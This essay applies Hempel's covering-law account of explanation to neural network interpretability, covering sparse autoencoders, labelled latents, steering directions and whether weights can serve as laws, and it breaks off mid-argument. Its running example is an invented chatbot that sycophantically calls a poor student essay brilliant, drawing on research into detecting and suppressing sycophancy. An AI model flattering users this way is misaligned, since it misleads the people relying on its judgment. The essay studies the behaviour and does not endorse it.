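# Whether Classifying a Phenomenon Explains It: Laws, Labels and Mechanisms in Science and in the Interpretability of Neural Networks

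## What it means to explain something by naming its kind

A categorical explanation answers a "why" question by saying what kind of thing something is. A doctor might say that a patient is tired because she is depressed, or a parent might say that an animal flies because it is a bird. Historians and sociologists also give such answers. Researchers who study neural networks, the computer systems behind chatbots, do so when they name patterns in a network's internal numbers and cite those names to explain its behaviour. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1940s over whether such answers explain anything and, if they do, what makes them explanatory.

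In an invented case, a student pastes a poor essay into a chatbot and asks for an opinion, and the chatbot calls the essay brilliant. Three people say why. The student's teacher says that the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it flatters its users and agrees with them too much. An analyst at the company that runs the chatbot looks at a record of its internal activity and says that a latent labelled "flattery" was active during the reply. (A latent is one item in a dictionary of patterns that researchers use to describe a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.) An experimenter says that training rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with people. She adds that a certain direction in its activations raises the probability of praise, and that the praise disappears when she suppresses this direction.

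Even if all of this is true, the three answers differ in how much they explain, and two terms from the philosophy of science help to describe the difference. The explanandum is the statement of what needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of statements that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces both terms to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, and adds that an explanandum can concern either a single event or a general pattern. How much the teacher learns from "it is sycophantic" depends on which of these needs explaining. If the explanandum is "the chatbot praised this poor essay", the answer adds that the praise was no fluke, but it comes close to repeating the explanandum if that is "the chatbot habitually praises poor work".

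Psychologists call categorical explanations "formal explanations". The stock example, used in *Are formal explanations mere placeholders or pointers?* (2023), is that Fido has four legs because he is a dog. The grammar of such an explanation does not show whether it is informative. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, point out that "bird" does not mean "able to fly", so calling a flying creature a bird adds something to the observation that it flies. But a carcinogen is by definition something that promotes cancer, so "alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen" explains nothing. They contrast this with the informative explanation that the products of alcohol's metabolism damage the DNA in cells.

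### Four questions

People who ask "why?" may want to know what something is, why it happened, how it works, or what else it will do, and a classification can answer any of these questions.

The teacher answers "what is this?". Hempel and Oppenheim, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, thought science should answer "Why?" rather than only "What?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately in every detail without explaining anything a biologist wants explained, such as how the species develops or behaves. Knowing what a thing is can still be very useful, since a student who learns that the chatbot's verdict was flattery knows to ignore it.

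An answer to "Why did it happen?" must identify what caused the praise. The experimenter's remark about training is an answer of this kind, but it is incomplete, because training rewarded agreement and the chatbot produced praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines the two separately. Sycophantic agreement is echoing a user's false claim, for instance that 18 − 12 = 5, while sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not any claim is correct. A reward for agreeing explains the praise only if learning to agree also makes a chatbot more likely to praise, and the experimenter has not said that it does.

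People who ask for an explanation sometimes want less than a cause. In the chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, the philosopher of history William Dray describes radio listeners who heard that a baseball fielder had caught a ball at the top of a twenty-foot fence. They could not see how that was possible until somebody told them that he had climbed the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform. This was all the explanation they needed, because it removed their reason for thinking the catch impossible, though it did not show that the catch had to happen.

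To answer "How does it work?", we have to describe a mechanism, meaning parts and activities organised so that together they produce the phenomenon. The experimenter has found one part, a direction that raises the probability of praise, but has not said what in the essay or the student's request activates it, or by what steps it changes the model's output. An activity that forms part of one explanation can also need explaining itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nerve cell's firing, which can be treated as a simple activity in an account of the brain and then be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels.

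The remaining question, "what else will it do?", is about cases nobody has examined. Someone who hears "sycophantic" will probably expect the chatbot to give in to users on arithmetic as well as praise their essays. That expectation is sound only if the category is projectible, meaning that its known members are a good guide to the unobserved properties of new ones. A classification can be true of the case that prompted it even if the category is not projectible.

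A similar division already exists for machine learning. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, borrows the vision scientist David Marr's questions about what a system does, why, how and where, and matches them to the people who need the answers. With a program that scores loan applications, a bank teller needs to know what goes in and what comes out, an examiner needs to know whether a foreign place of birth raised the risk score, and an engineer repairing the program needs to know its inner variables. Zednik uses "why" more narrowly than usual, to ask how a system's behaviour corresponds to regularities in its surroundings. On his account, a network that reads handwriting outputs "2" because the image depicts a 2. This is a legitimate categorical explanation because it shows that the network is doing its job, although it doesn't show how.

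### Two simple positions

Dray thought that classification could explain in its own right. His example, which Hempel discusses in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, comes from a history of Britain. The historian Ramsey Muir describes enclosures of farmland, early industrial production and better roads in the eighteenth century, then adds that all this was not merely an economic change but a social revolution. Muir gives no causes at this point, but according to Dray he still explains the events, because he finds a satisfactory classification for them as a group by saying that together they amount to a so-and-so. Hempel agreed that such a remark may explain, but held that any explanatory force it has comes from general hypotheses behind the concept. He was applying his covering-law account, on which explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given a general law and the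 circumstances. Both philosophers can be cited in support of the simple view that to explain a thing is to bring it under something general, whether a concept or a law.

The opposing position is that to classify is only to name. Molière mocked explanations of this kind through a medical candidate who says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue". In a footnote, Hempel quotes the sociologist George Homans, who complained that much of the theory in his field consisted of "systems of categories, or pigeonholes" into which theorists fitted aspects of social behaviour. Homans had no objection to categories as such, but he thought explanation was impossible without general propositions about how they relate to one another.

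Classifying a phenomenon does not always explain it, but it can do more than name it. Hempel observed that one could truthfully classify Muir's events as changes that involved more than 1,000 people and affected more than 100 square miles. This brings them under a general concept without helping anyone understand them. But a person who learns that the shape on a branch is a bird and not a bat can expect feathers and eggs. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, partly defend even the dormitive virtue, because the medieval scholars whom Molière mocked used such terms for real powers inside a substance, so the name could point towards a cause that nobody had yet described. Whether a given name points to a real cause is a question of fact that has to be settled case by case.

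### What interpretability researchers measure and name

The analyst and the experimenter both rely on interpretability research, the attempt to work out from a neural network's internals how it produces its outputs. A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these using stored numbers called weights, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero, and repeats these calculations through many layers. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the input is text split into words and pieces of words, and the final layer gives a probability for every possible next piece. Zednik explains that developers choose the general design and the learning procedure but typically not the weights, which training adjusts automatically. A developer can therefore look up every weight in the chatbot and still not know why the essay drew praise.

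An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that part of a network computes for a given input. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations change with the input, so a record of what happened during a particular reply is a record of activations. Early work on image networks suggested that single units might represent single properties, such as redness or a vertical edge. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect larger networks represent each property as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions among the activations of many units.

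A feature is a pattern or direction of this kind that researchers interpret as representing something. Williams and colleagues note that some people use the word for the internal component and others for the property outside the network that the component represents. The difference matters for the essay. "The flattery feature was active" may mean that a direction was strongly present in the activations, or it may mean only that there was flattery, in which case the analyst has told the teacher nothing new. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) avoid the confusion by using "feature" for the concept itself and "latent" for a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned, which may or may not encode the concept.

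A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bolik and colleagues,

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the activation, b a fixed starting list, each d a direction in the dictionary, and each f a number, zero or above, that says how much of that direction is present. A latent is one item in the dictionary, and it is active when its f is greater than zero.

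A toy case with three numbers shows the arithmetic; real activations have hundreds or thousands. Suppose that at some point in the reply the activation is (4, 10, 9) and the starting list is (1, 0, 1), which leaves (3, 10, 8) to account for. The dictionary has five items, among them

- d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with the label "flattery"
- d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the label "student essays"

Five times d₁ is (3, 4, 0) and ten times d₂ is (0, 6, 8), and these add up to exactly (3, 10, 8). So the "flattery" latent is active at strength 5, the "student essays" latent at strength 10, and the other three are at zero.

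The SAE computes these strengths with a separate set of weights. If its weights for the "flattery" latent are (0.6, 0.8, −0.6), the latent's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5. For an activation that contained only the essay item, the strength would be 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 0, and the latent would be inactive. Training pushes the SAE to reproduce the original activation closely by adding up the items, each multiplied by its strength, and to keep few items active at a time.

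This procedure does not guarantee a unique dictionary. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE as if it revealed the one true set of features. In the toy case, another dictionary might contain an item that points along (3, 10, 8), labeled something like "kind words about schoolwork". That dictionary would account for the same activation with one active latent instead of two, and an analyst who used it would have given the teacher a different answer.

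The experimenter's claim also relies on the idea of intervention, which means changing one variable from outside, leaving other routes to the outcome untouched, and checking whether the outcome changes. Here she would subtract the "flattery" part, turning (4, 10, 9) into (1, 6, 9), and let the remaining layers run on the altered numbers. The direction need not come from an SAE. Vennemeyer and colleagues take the mean activation over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over examples that do not. They then add this direction to amplify the behaviour, or subtract it to suppress the behaviour.

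A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out some part of the network's computation. In the essay case, it might run from a component that responds to a student's request for approval, through the "flattery" direction, to a higher probability for the word "brilliant". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes the field of mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering networks into features and circuits. A finished circuit would explain how the computation works, whereas a list of labelled latents mostly identifies what each latent is.

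Labelled lists, however, are a large part of what the field produces. The SAE itself contains only numbers, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which a latent is active and then proposes a name. The dictionary that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines has about 131,000 latents, far too many for people to study one by one, so a language model writes the descriptions. One latent there is described as "references to female individuals". Public platforms such as Neuronpedia provide tools for producing these descriptions, and researchers also score them by how well they predict where a latent is active.

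Research on sycophancy already includes claims like the analyst's. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) selects a set of SAE latents for the behaviour and considers the worry that they might track politeness, wordiness or a cheerful tone instead. The same worry applies to the essay example. If the latent labelled "flattery" is active wherever a text contains compliments, even quoted ones, its activity during the reply may indicate that the chatbot was writing praise without having helped cause that praise. The label would be accurate, but a developer who relied on it to fix the chatbot's sycophancy could be working on the wrong part of the network.

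## Writing the explanation out as an argument: the covering-law account

The teacher, the analyst and the experimenter each answered in a sentence or two, and left the listener to work out how their facts lead to the praise. To check whether they do, we can write each answer as an argument, with premises and a conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the best-known pattern for this:

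- C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ: statements about the particular case (the conditions)
- L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ: general laws
- therefore E: the statement that needs explaining

The conditions and laws together are the explanans, and E is the explanandum. Dray called the laws in such an argument "covering laws", and the whole account took its name from that phrase. Hempel called this version the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "lawful".

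Hempel and Oppenheim require four things of a sound explanation:

1. E must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include at least one general law, and the deduction must fail without it.
3. The premises must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could test them, at least in principle.
4. The premises must be true.

To meet the truth requirement, the premises must be true, not just strongly supported by evidence. If strong evidence were enough, an explanation could be correct until later findings refuted it. Hempel and Oppenheim think it more natural to say that such an explanation was never correct, although people once had good reason to believe it.

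### A thermometer in hot water

When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops a little before it rises. Hempel and Oppenheim use this as their opening example, and it fits the pattern as follows:

- C₁: The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- C₂: Someone plunges it into hot water.
- L₁: Glass and mercury expand as they get hotter.
- L₂: For the same rise in temperature, mercury expands considerably more than glass.
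- L₃: Glass conducts heat slowly.
- E: The mercury column first drops and then rises.

C₂ and L₃ imply that the glass warms up before the mercury does. The tube expands (L₁), which leaves more room inside it, so the surface of the mercury drops. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the tube (L₂), so the column rises.

Deleting L₃ shows why the deduction needs its laws. The remaining premises allow the heat to reach the glass and the mercury at the same moment. The column would then rise from the start, so those premises give no reason to expect a drop.

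### Where the classification goes

A classification is one of the conditions. In the simplest case the argument has three lines:

- C: a is an F.
- L: All F are G.
- E: a is G.

"This key conducts electricity because it is a metal" is an explanation of this kind. It relies on the unstated law that all metals conduct electricity. Without that law, "it is a metal" and "it conducts electricity" are two unconnected facts about the key.

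The nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons thought that some explanations need no law. For example, he thought we can explain shooting stars by identifying them as pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this identification explains nothing about shooting stars unless we also assume the laws by which friction produces heat and light. Someone who didn't know those laws could accept that a piece of a comet was passing through the air and still have no reason to expect a bright streak.

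A medical diagnosis works in the same way. In one of Hempel's examples, Otto has a runny nose, inflamed eyes and spots on the linings of his cheeks, and his doctor diagnoses measles. The diagnosis explains his symptoms because there are generalisations about which symptoms measles produces, in what order they appear and how the illness usually progresses. If the doctor had just made up a name for these three symptoms, she would have had no such generalisations to draw on.

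The experimenter's two answers about the essay, one about training and one about a direction in the activations, also state conditions and mostly leave out the laws.

| Answer | Condition | Law it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | The chatbot is sycophantic. | Sycophantic chatbots praise poor work when its author asks for an opinion. |
| Analyst | The "flattery" latent was active during the reply. | When this latent is active during a reply about someone's work, the reply praises the work. |
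| Experimenter, on training | Training rewarded the chatbot for agreeing with people. | Chatbots that learn to agree with people also learn to praise their work. |
| Experimenter, on the direction | The direction was present during the reply. | When this direction is present, the chatbot is more likely to praise. |

Only the experimenter supplied a law, and it covers only the direction. She did not say how much more likely the praise becomes, so we cannot tell whether we should have expected it. Labelling the latent "flattery" may make the law the analyst needs sound obvious, but it does not show that the chatbot's replies contain praise whenever the latent is active.

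The teacher's answer attributes a disposition to the chatbot, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain circumstances. Hempel analyses such answers using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a window pane that breaks because it is brittle. Brittleness alone does not explain the break, since a brittle pane can go a century without breaking. The argument also needs the condition that a stone struck the pane, and the law that brittle things break when something strikes them sharply. Similarly, the teacher must add that a student showed the chatbot a poor essay and asked for an opinion.

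Hempel considers the objection that the law about brittle things only defines "brittle". He grants that the objection has some weight if a disposition shows itself in just one way. But most dispositions used in explanations show themselves in several ways. For example, attracting iron filings to its ends is only one sign that an iron bar is magnetic.

Even with the law included, the premises may explain less than they seem to. Freud wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes under a date in September, and attributed the slip to his wish that a patient due on that day in October would come sooner. Hempel points out that Freud's theory implies at most that, if he makes a slip, it will express the wish in some way. Hempel calls such an explanation partial, because it accounts for a slip of that general sort but not for the particular words Freud wrote. Similarly, the teacher's premises, even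 with the law added, imply only that the chatbot praised the essay, not that it called the essay brilliant.

### A name with no laws attached

Some biologists, the neovitalists, explained the phenomena of life by an "entelechy" or vital force in living things. Hempel and Oppenheim reject this explanation because the neovitalists had no way of testing, even indirectly, whether an entelechy is present, and no laws about how it acts. In the terms of the four conditions, the neovitalists' statements lacked empirical content, and their explanans contained no law. Hempel and Oppenheim do not object to the entelechy for being invisible. Gravitational fields are invisible too, and physicists need them to explain how bodies move, but physicists can test at least indirectly whether a field is present, and they have laws about how strong it is and how objects move in it.

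Hempel and Oppenheim conclude from this that "explanatory power never resides in a concept, but always in the general laws" in which the concept functions. They also suggest that the entelechy appealed to people because the metaphor sounds familiar, and we easily mistake familiarity for understanding. But the free fall of a stone is more familiar than the law of gravitation that explains it, so a good explanation need not be familiar.

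The philosopher Michael Scriven thought this requirement was too strict. In his example, you reach for a dictionary and your knee knocks the table, tipping over a bottle of ink that ruins the carpet. You know what happened, and so would a caveman who had never heard of a law of physics. Hempel replied that the word "because" already implies a law, which distinguishes "the carpet is stained because I knocked the table" from a story in which the stain merely appeared after the knock. The caveman's explanation is also less certain than it looks. If he assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to leave a stain.

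Hempel's reply depends on a theory of causation that not everyone accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he and other early defenders of the account took every causal claim to imply a regularity linking cause and effect. Someone who rejects that theory can agree that "because" means more than "after" and still deny that the extra meaning involves a law.

But Hempel does not require people to state the laws or even know them. He says a causal claim without its laws is "like a note saying that there is a treasure hidden somewhere". The claim becomes more useful as research narrows down what the laws are. For the ink, we can already state some of them, such as those about how liquids run out of tilted bottles, and could find more, whereas the neovitalists gave no indication of where to look for laws.

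### Laws and accidents

How strict it is to require that an explanation contain a law depends on what we count as a law. Suppose all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald, and Harry Smith is a member. It follows that Harry Smith is bald, but, as Hempel says, this does not explain why he is bald. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" has the same grammatical form, yet it helps to explain why a cylinder of oxygen expanded after it was heated.

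One difference, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out, is that a law also covers cases that never arose. If somebody had heated a gas that in fact stayed cold, it would have expanded. But we have no reason to think Robert Crocker would be bald if he had been on the board. The teacher can apply the same test to her unspoken law. If "this chatbot praises poor work" merely sums up the conversations she has seen, she cannot infer from it what the chatbot would have said about an essay nobody showed it.

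Hempel rules out any generalisation that is equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. "Every member of the class consisting of a, b and c has the property P" means the same as "a has P, b has P and c has P", so using it to explain why a has P puts the explanandum among the premises. This can be harder to notice when the list has only one entry. Hempel imagines somebody explaining Hitler's decision to invade Russia by the general statement that anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia. Only Hitler is exactly like Hitler, so the statement just repeats that he decided to invade.

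A rule that laws cannot be lists of particular cases does not exclude "all members of the school board are bald", because that statement does not say who the members are. We also cannot require a law to have a minimum number of cases. Astronomers could derive a statement about double stars whose two components have exactly equal mass from the laws of celestial mechanics, and it would be a law even if only one such pair existed, or none.

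In their 1948 paper, Hempel and Oppenheim tried to exclude such accidents by barring fundamental laws from mentioning particular objects. "Every apple in this basket is red" fails because it mentions a particular basket. But they saw that a newly defined word could refer to the basket indirectly. If "ferple" means "either an apple in that basket at that time or a sample of ferric oxide", then "everything ferple is red" is true and doesn't mention the basket. So they allowed fundamental laws to contain only "purely qualitative" terms, such as "soft" or "green", whose meaning involves no particular object. They admitted that they couldn't define this class of terms precisely.

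Goodman proposed a different criterion: whether examined cases support expectations about unexamined ones. He called generalisations that meet it "projectible", and thought projectibility depends mainly on how often people have already used the same terms to generalise from known cases to new ones. Hempel found this criterion too lenient, because it would still admit some finite lists. By 1965 he had no satisfactory definition of a law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no later account has won general acceptance.

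The question matters most outside physics. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two forms of a gene has a probability of 0.5 of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists use this law routinely, although it has known exceptions. According to the Encyclopedia, some philosophers conclude that a generalisation can explain without being a law, while others conclude that laws can have exceptions. Any generalisation about sycophantic chatbots will raise the same difficulty. Even without a definition of a law, though, the teacher can check whether her generalisation holds for essays that are new to the chatbot.

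### When the law gives only a probability

Even a sycophantic chatbot presumably criticises some poor essays, so the teacher's law can at best be statistical. For such cases Hempel added a second model, inductive-statistical explanation, in which the premises make the explanandum probable without entailing it. His simplest example is an urn that contains 999 white balls and one black ball:

- L: The probability that a draw from this urn produces a white ball is 0.999.
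- C: This was a draw from the urn.
- E: The ball was white. [0.999]

The number in brackets measures how strongly the premises support E. Hempel wants it to be fairly close to 1, but thinks any exact minimum would be arbitrary. The fairness of a coin helps to explain why 10,000 tosses produced between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, since that result has a probability of more than 0.95. It does not explain why a particular toss came up heads, since the probability of that is only one half.

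This model has a problem that the deductive one lacks. True premises cannot entail opposite conclusions, but they can make opposite conclusions highly probable, because every case belongs to many classes. Hempel imagines being surprised that 27 November is warm and sunny in Stanford. Someone explains that 95 per cent of November days there are warm and sunny. But the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20 per cent of the days that follow such a day are warm and sunny, so the probability of a cool or cloudy day was 0.8. Both sets of premises are true, so somebody could have produced an explanation whatever the weather had been.

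Hempel's solution is the requirement of maximal specificity. Suppose an explanation places a case in class F and cites the probability r that a member of F is G. If the premises, together with everything that science currently accepts, imply that the case also belongs to a narrower class within F, they must also imply that the probability of G in that class is r.

Hempel makes an exception for probabilities that hold by mathematics alone. We know that 27 November was warm and sunny, so it belongs to the class of warm and sunny November days, in which the probability of warm and sunny weather is trivially 1. Without the exception, this class would disqualify every statistical explanation of the weather that day. The exception does not cover the class of November days in Stanford that follow a cold and rainy day, so if the probability of warm and sunny weather in that class is not 0.95, the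 first explanation fails.

With this requirement, two explanations can no longer make opposite outcomes nearly certain. Suppose that one gives G a probability r₁ because the case is an F, and another gives not-G a probability r₂ because it is an H. If both meet the requirement, then among things that are both F and H, the probability of G is r₁ and that of not-G is r₂, so r₁ and r₂ must add up to 1. If both numbers are close to 1, at least one of the explanations does not meet the requirement.

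An explanation can meet the requirement without mentioning every known detail. Radon has a half-life of 3.82 days, which explains why a sample of 10 milligrams had shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.6 milligrams after 7.64 days. The explanation can leave out the temperature of the room, because temperature does not affect the rate of decay. But suppose someone weighed the radon an hour before the 7.64 days were up and found 2.7 milligrams. It was then very unlikely to fall below 2.6 milligrams in the time left, so the half-life and the starting mass no longer explain the result.

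Whether a statistical explanation is acceptable therefore depends on what people know at the time. If the teacher found that sycophantic chatbots praise 95 per cent of poor essays, this would explain the praise as long as she knew nothing more specific. If she then learned that this student had asked for harsh criticism, and that sycophantic chatbots praise only 10 per cent of poor essays after such a request, she would have to withdraw the explanation, even though the chatbot was just as sycophantic as before.

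### Explaining a law

People also ask why a regularity holds, for instance why the chatbot habitually praises poor work. Hempel and Oppenheim thought answers to such questions follow the same pattern, with a more general law among the premises. For example, light obeys the law of refraction because it is a wave phenomenon of a certain type, and all wave phenomena of that type obey the law.

Hempel later added that a theory often corrects the law it explains. Under Galileo's law, a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, but Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases slightly as the body approaches the ground. Newton's theory therefore strictly contradicts Galileo's law, though it also shows that the law is almost exactly right for short falls.

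In a footnote to their 1948 paper, however, Hempel and Oppenheim say that they have no precise definition for explanations of laws, and their formal definition covers only particular events. The difficulty is that a law can be deduced from a stronger law without being explained. For example, Kepler's laws of planetary motion combined with Boyle's law about gases make a stronger law, from which Kepler's laws follow, but this only explains Kepler's laws by themselves. Deriving them from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation is a real explanation. Telling the two derivations apart requires a criterion for when one law is more comprehensive than another, and Hempel and Oppenheim had none.

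This gap matters when the teacher asks why the chatbot has the habit, instead of why it gave the single reply. She could deduce that the chatbot habitually praises poor work from the statement "This chatbot habitually praises poor work, and metals conduct electricity." Nobody would call that an explanation, but it fits the basic pattern, which requires only a deduction from a stronger general statement.

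### Explanation and prediction

If the premises of an explanation imply E, then anyone who had known them in time could have predicted E. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. They differ only in whether we know that E happened and look for the premises, or know the premises and infer E.

Hempel illustrates the value of this with the work of Evangelista Torricelli. Pumps of the time could not raise water more than about 34 feet, and Torricelli explained this by saying that we live under a sea of air, whose weight pushes the water up the pipe. In classifying the air as a sea, he assumed that it obeys the same laws of pressure as water. It followed that the air should support a column of mercury, which is about 14 times as dense as water, to a height of 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half. Torricelli confirmed this by experiment.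 A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme and found that the column became shorter as he climbed, as the explanation also implied.

Critics attacked the claim that explanation and prediction share a structure, and in 1965 Hempel split it into two claims. He defended one of them, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, arguing that an answer to "why did it happen?" has to give some reason to expect that it would happen.

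Scriven's counterexample was paresis, a disease that only people with syphilis develop, and only a small proportion of them. We explain a patient's paresis by his syphilis, although on the same evidence we would have predicted that he would not get it. Hempel replies that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis. If it did, he argues, we could also explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Hempel's position is consistent, but it implies that a doctor who traces paresis to syphilis has not yet explained it, even though she has surely told the patient something about why he is ill.

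Scriven also described a man who murders his wife out of jealousy. Before the murder, nobody could have known that his jealousy was strong enough to make him kill her, so nobody could have predicted that he would. Hempel replied that his own claim is conditional. If someone had known the premises in time, they could have predicted the murder, and it does not matter that the only evidence for one of the premises came later.

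He calls such explanations self-evidencing and argues that they need not be circular. Dark lines in a star's spectrum may be our only evidence that its atmosphere contains hydrogen, but the hydrogen still explains the lines. This explanation has strong support because, according to well-tested theory, those lines appear only if hydrogen is present. If the praise for this one essay is the teacher's only evidence that the chatbot is sycophantic, her explanation is self-evidencing too, but she has no such theory to support it.

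Hempel left open the converse claim, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles and reliably predict the fever, but we would not say that a patient has a fever because he had the spots. Hempel suspected that the generalisation behind this prediction is not a law, since a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the illness. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out that some predictions use no law. We may be able to use a long record of a coin's tosses to predict roughly what percentage of the next thousand will be heads, but the record does not explain that percentage.

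Hempel noticed a further difficulty, which arises even when the law is beyond doubt. A simple pendulum of length l takes a time t = 2π√(l/g) to complete a full swing, where g is the acceleration of free fall. We can deduce a time of two seconds from a length of 100 centimetres, or the length from the time. Most people would say that the length explains the time and not the other way round. Hempel doubted that this common-sense preference has clear grounds, since the only way to change the time of a given pendulum in a given place is to change its length. Later critics thought the preference was sound and the account was flawed. They collected other valid deductions that explain nothing, such as deducing the height of a flagpole from its shadow, or a man's failure to become pregnant from his taking birth-control pills.

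## Whether a neural network's own weights can serve as the covering law

Anyone who has a neural network's weights and input can calculate the output and write out the calculation as a deductive argument. If such an argument is a covering-law explanation, the company that runs the chatbot can already explain why the essay drew praise. It only has to print out the weights, without labeling any latents.

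Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a neural network's own weights can serve as the covering law. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in a clinic its classifications matched those of experts 90 per cent of the time. To explain why it put a particular image in a particular class, the authors would list every weight, the connections between the nodes, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises.

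### A deduction with one neuron

A network with a single neuron is small enough to write out in full. Suppose that it praises or criticises a student's essay based on how many times the student asks for approval (x₁) and how many mistakes the essay contains (x₂).

- C₁: The network's weights are 2 and −0.5, and its added constant is −1.
- C₂: The student asks for approval 3 times, and the essay contains 4 mistakes.
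- L₁: A neuron of this type computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and b its constant, and gives praise the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
- L₂: A network of this type outputs the more probable verdict.
- E: The network praises the essay.

Here z = 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 3, so the probability of praise is about 0.95 and the network praises the essay.

This version puts the weights among the conditions. Erasmus and his co-authors put them among the laws, and we can do the same by merging C₁, L₁ and L₂ into one statement. Praise is the more probable verdict whenever z is above zero, so:

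- L: For any x₁ and x₂, this network praises the essay if 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1 is above zero, and otherwise criticises it.

A chatbot's weights determine only the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the software around the network usually picks each piece partly at random. An argument concluding that the chatbot wrote "brilliant" would therefore be statistical.

### Explaining and understanding

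The mammogram network has far more weights than the one-neuron network, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that this makes no difference. According to what they call the indefeasibility thesis, an explanation remains an explanation however much complexity is added to it. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because somebody has brought a magnet close, and magnetic fields attract iron and steel. We could replace that law with several detailed laws about forces and motion that together imply it. The argument would be harder to understand, but its conclusion would still follow from laws and conditions. Erasmus and colleagues apply the thesis even to irrelevant additions. If someone explains why salt dissolves and adds a claim about "hexed" salt, they hold that the (now worse) explanation is still an explanation.

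On this view, a network that people call inexplicable does have an explanation, but they don't understand it. Whether someone understands an explanation depends partly on who they are, so an engineer may follow one that baffles a radiologist. Erasmus and his co-authors define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, its law is h(x) = |x|, but someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler law f(x) = x. Another method is to train a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to imitate the network. But trees that imitate a useful network accurately tend to be very large, so they may be no easier to understand.

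Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, disputes the starting point, arguing that citing the whole model, its training and its data does not explain an output because nobody could grasp so much. He accepts a full description of a very simple model as a full answer, so he could accept the one-neuron argument and reject the one about mammograms. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Both sides accept that a printout of the weights would not help a patient understand the result.

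### Whether anyone can write a true explanation

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), Páez makes the more serious charge that the argument from weights fails by Hempel's own standards. He thinks the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes of an output, which exist whether or not anybody can describe them. It is false if it means that somebody can always write a true text that explains the output. Erasmus and his co-authors say they mean texts, so they have to show that such texts are available.

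Páez argues that a network's weights cannot serve as the covering law because of the identifiability problem in statistics. Many settings of the weights predict equally well, so even a very large training set cannot single out one of them. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Páez concludes that we cannot verify which of the equivalent models produced a given output, and so cannot know that any description of that model is true.

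This objection doesn't apply to a developer, who can read the weights from a file, because the identifiability problem affects people who try to infer them from data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers who have a network's weights know them exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, which is rare in science. The objection does apply to the teacher, who can only type questions into the chatbot. She therefore cannot write the explanation, but someone with the weights might be able to.

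Equivalent settings matter because they show that the exact weights include detail that makes no difference to the verdict. If we double the three numbers in the one-neuron network to 4, −1 and −2, then z doubles too and its sign stays the same, so the network gives the same verdict on every essay. Both versions praise an essay exactly when 4x₁ is greater than x₂ + 2.

### Whether the weights have to make sense

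Páez also argues that, even if we could see all the weights, we could not connect them to features of the input. In the one-neuron network we can, because each extra mistake lowers z by 0.5, whatever the student has asked for. But in larger networks, the effect of one input usually depends on the others.

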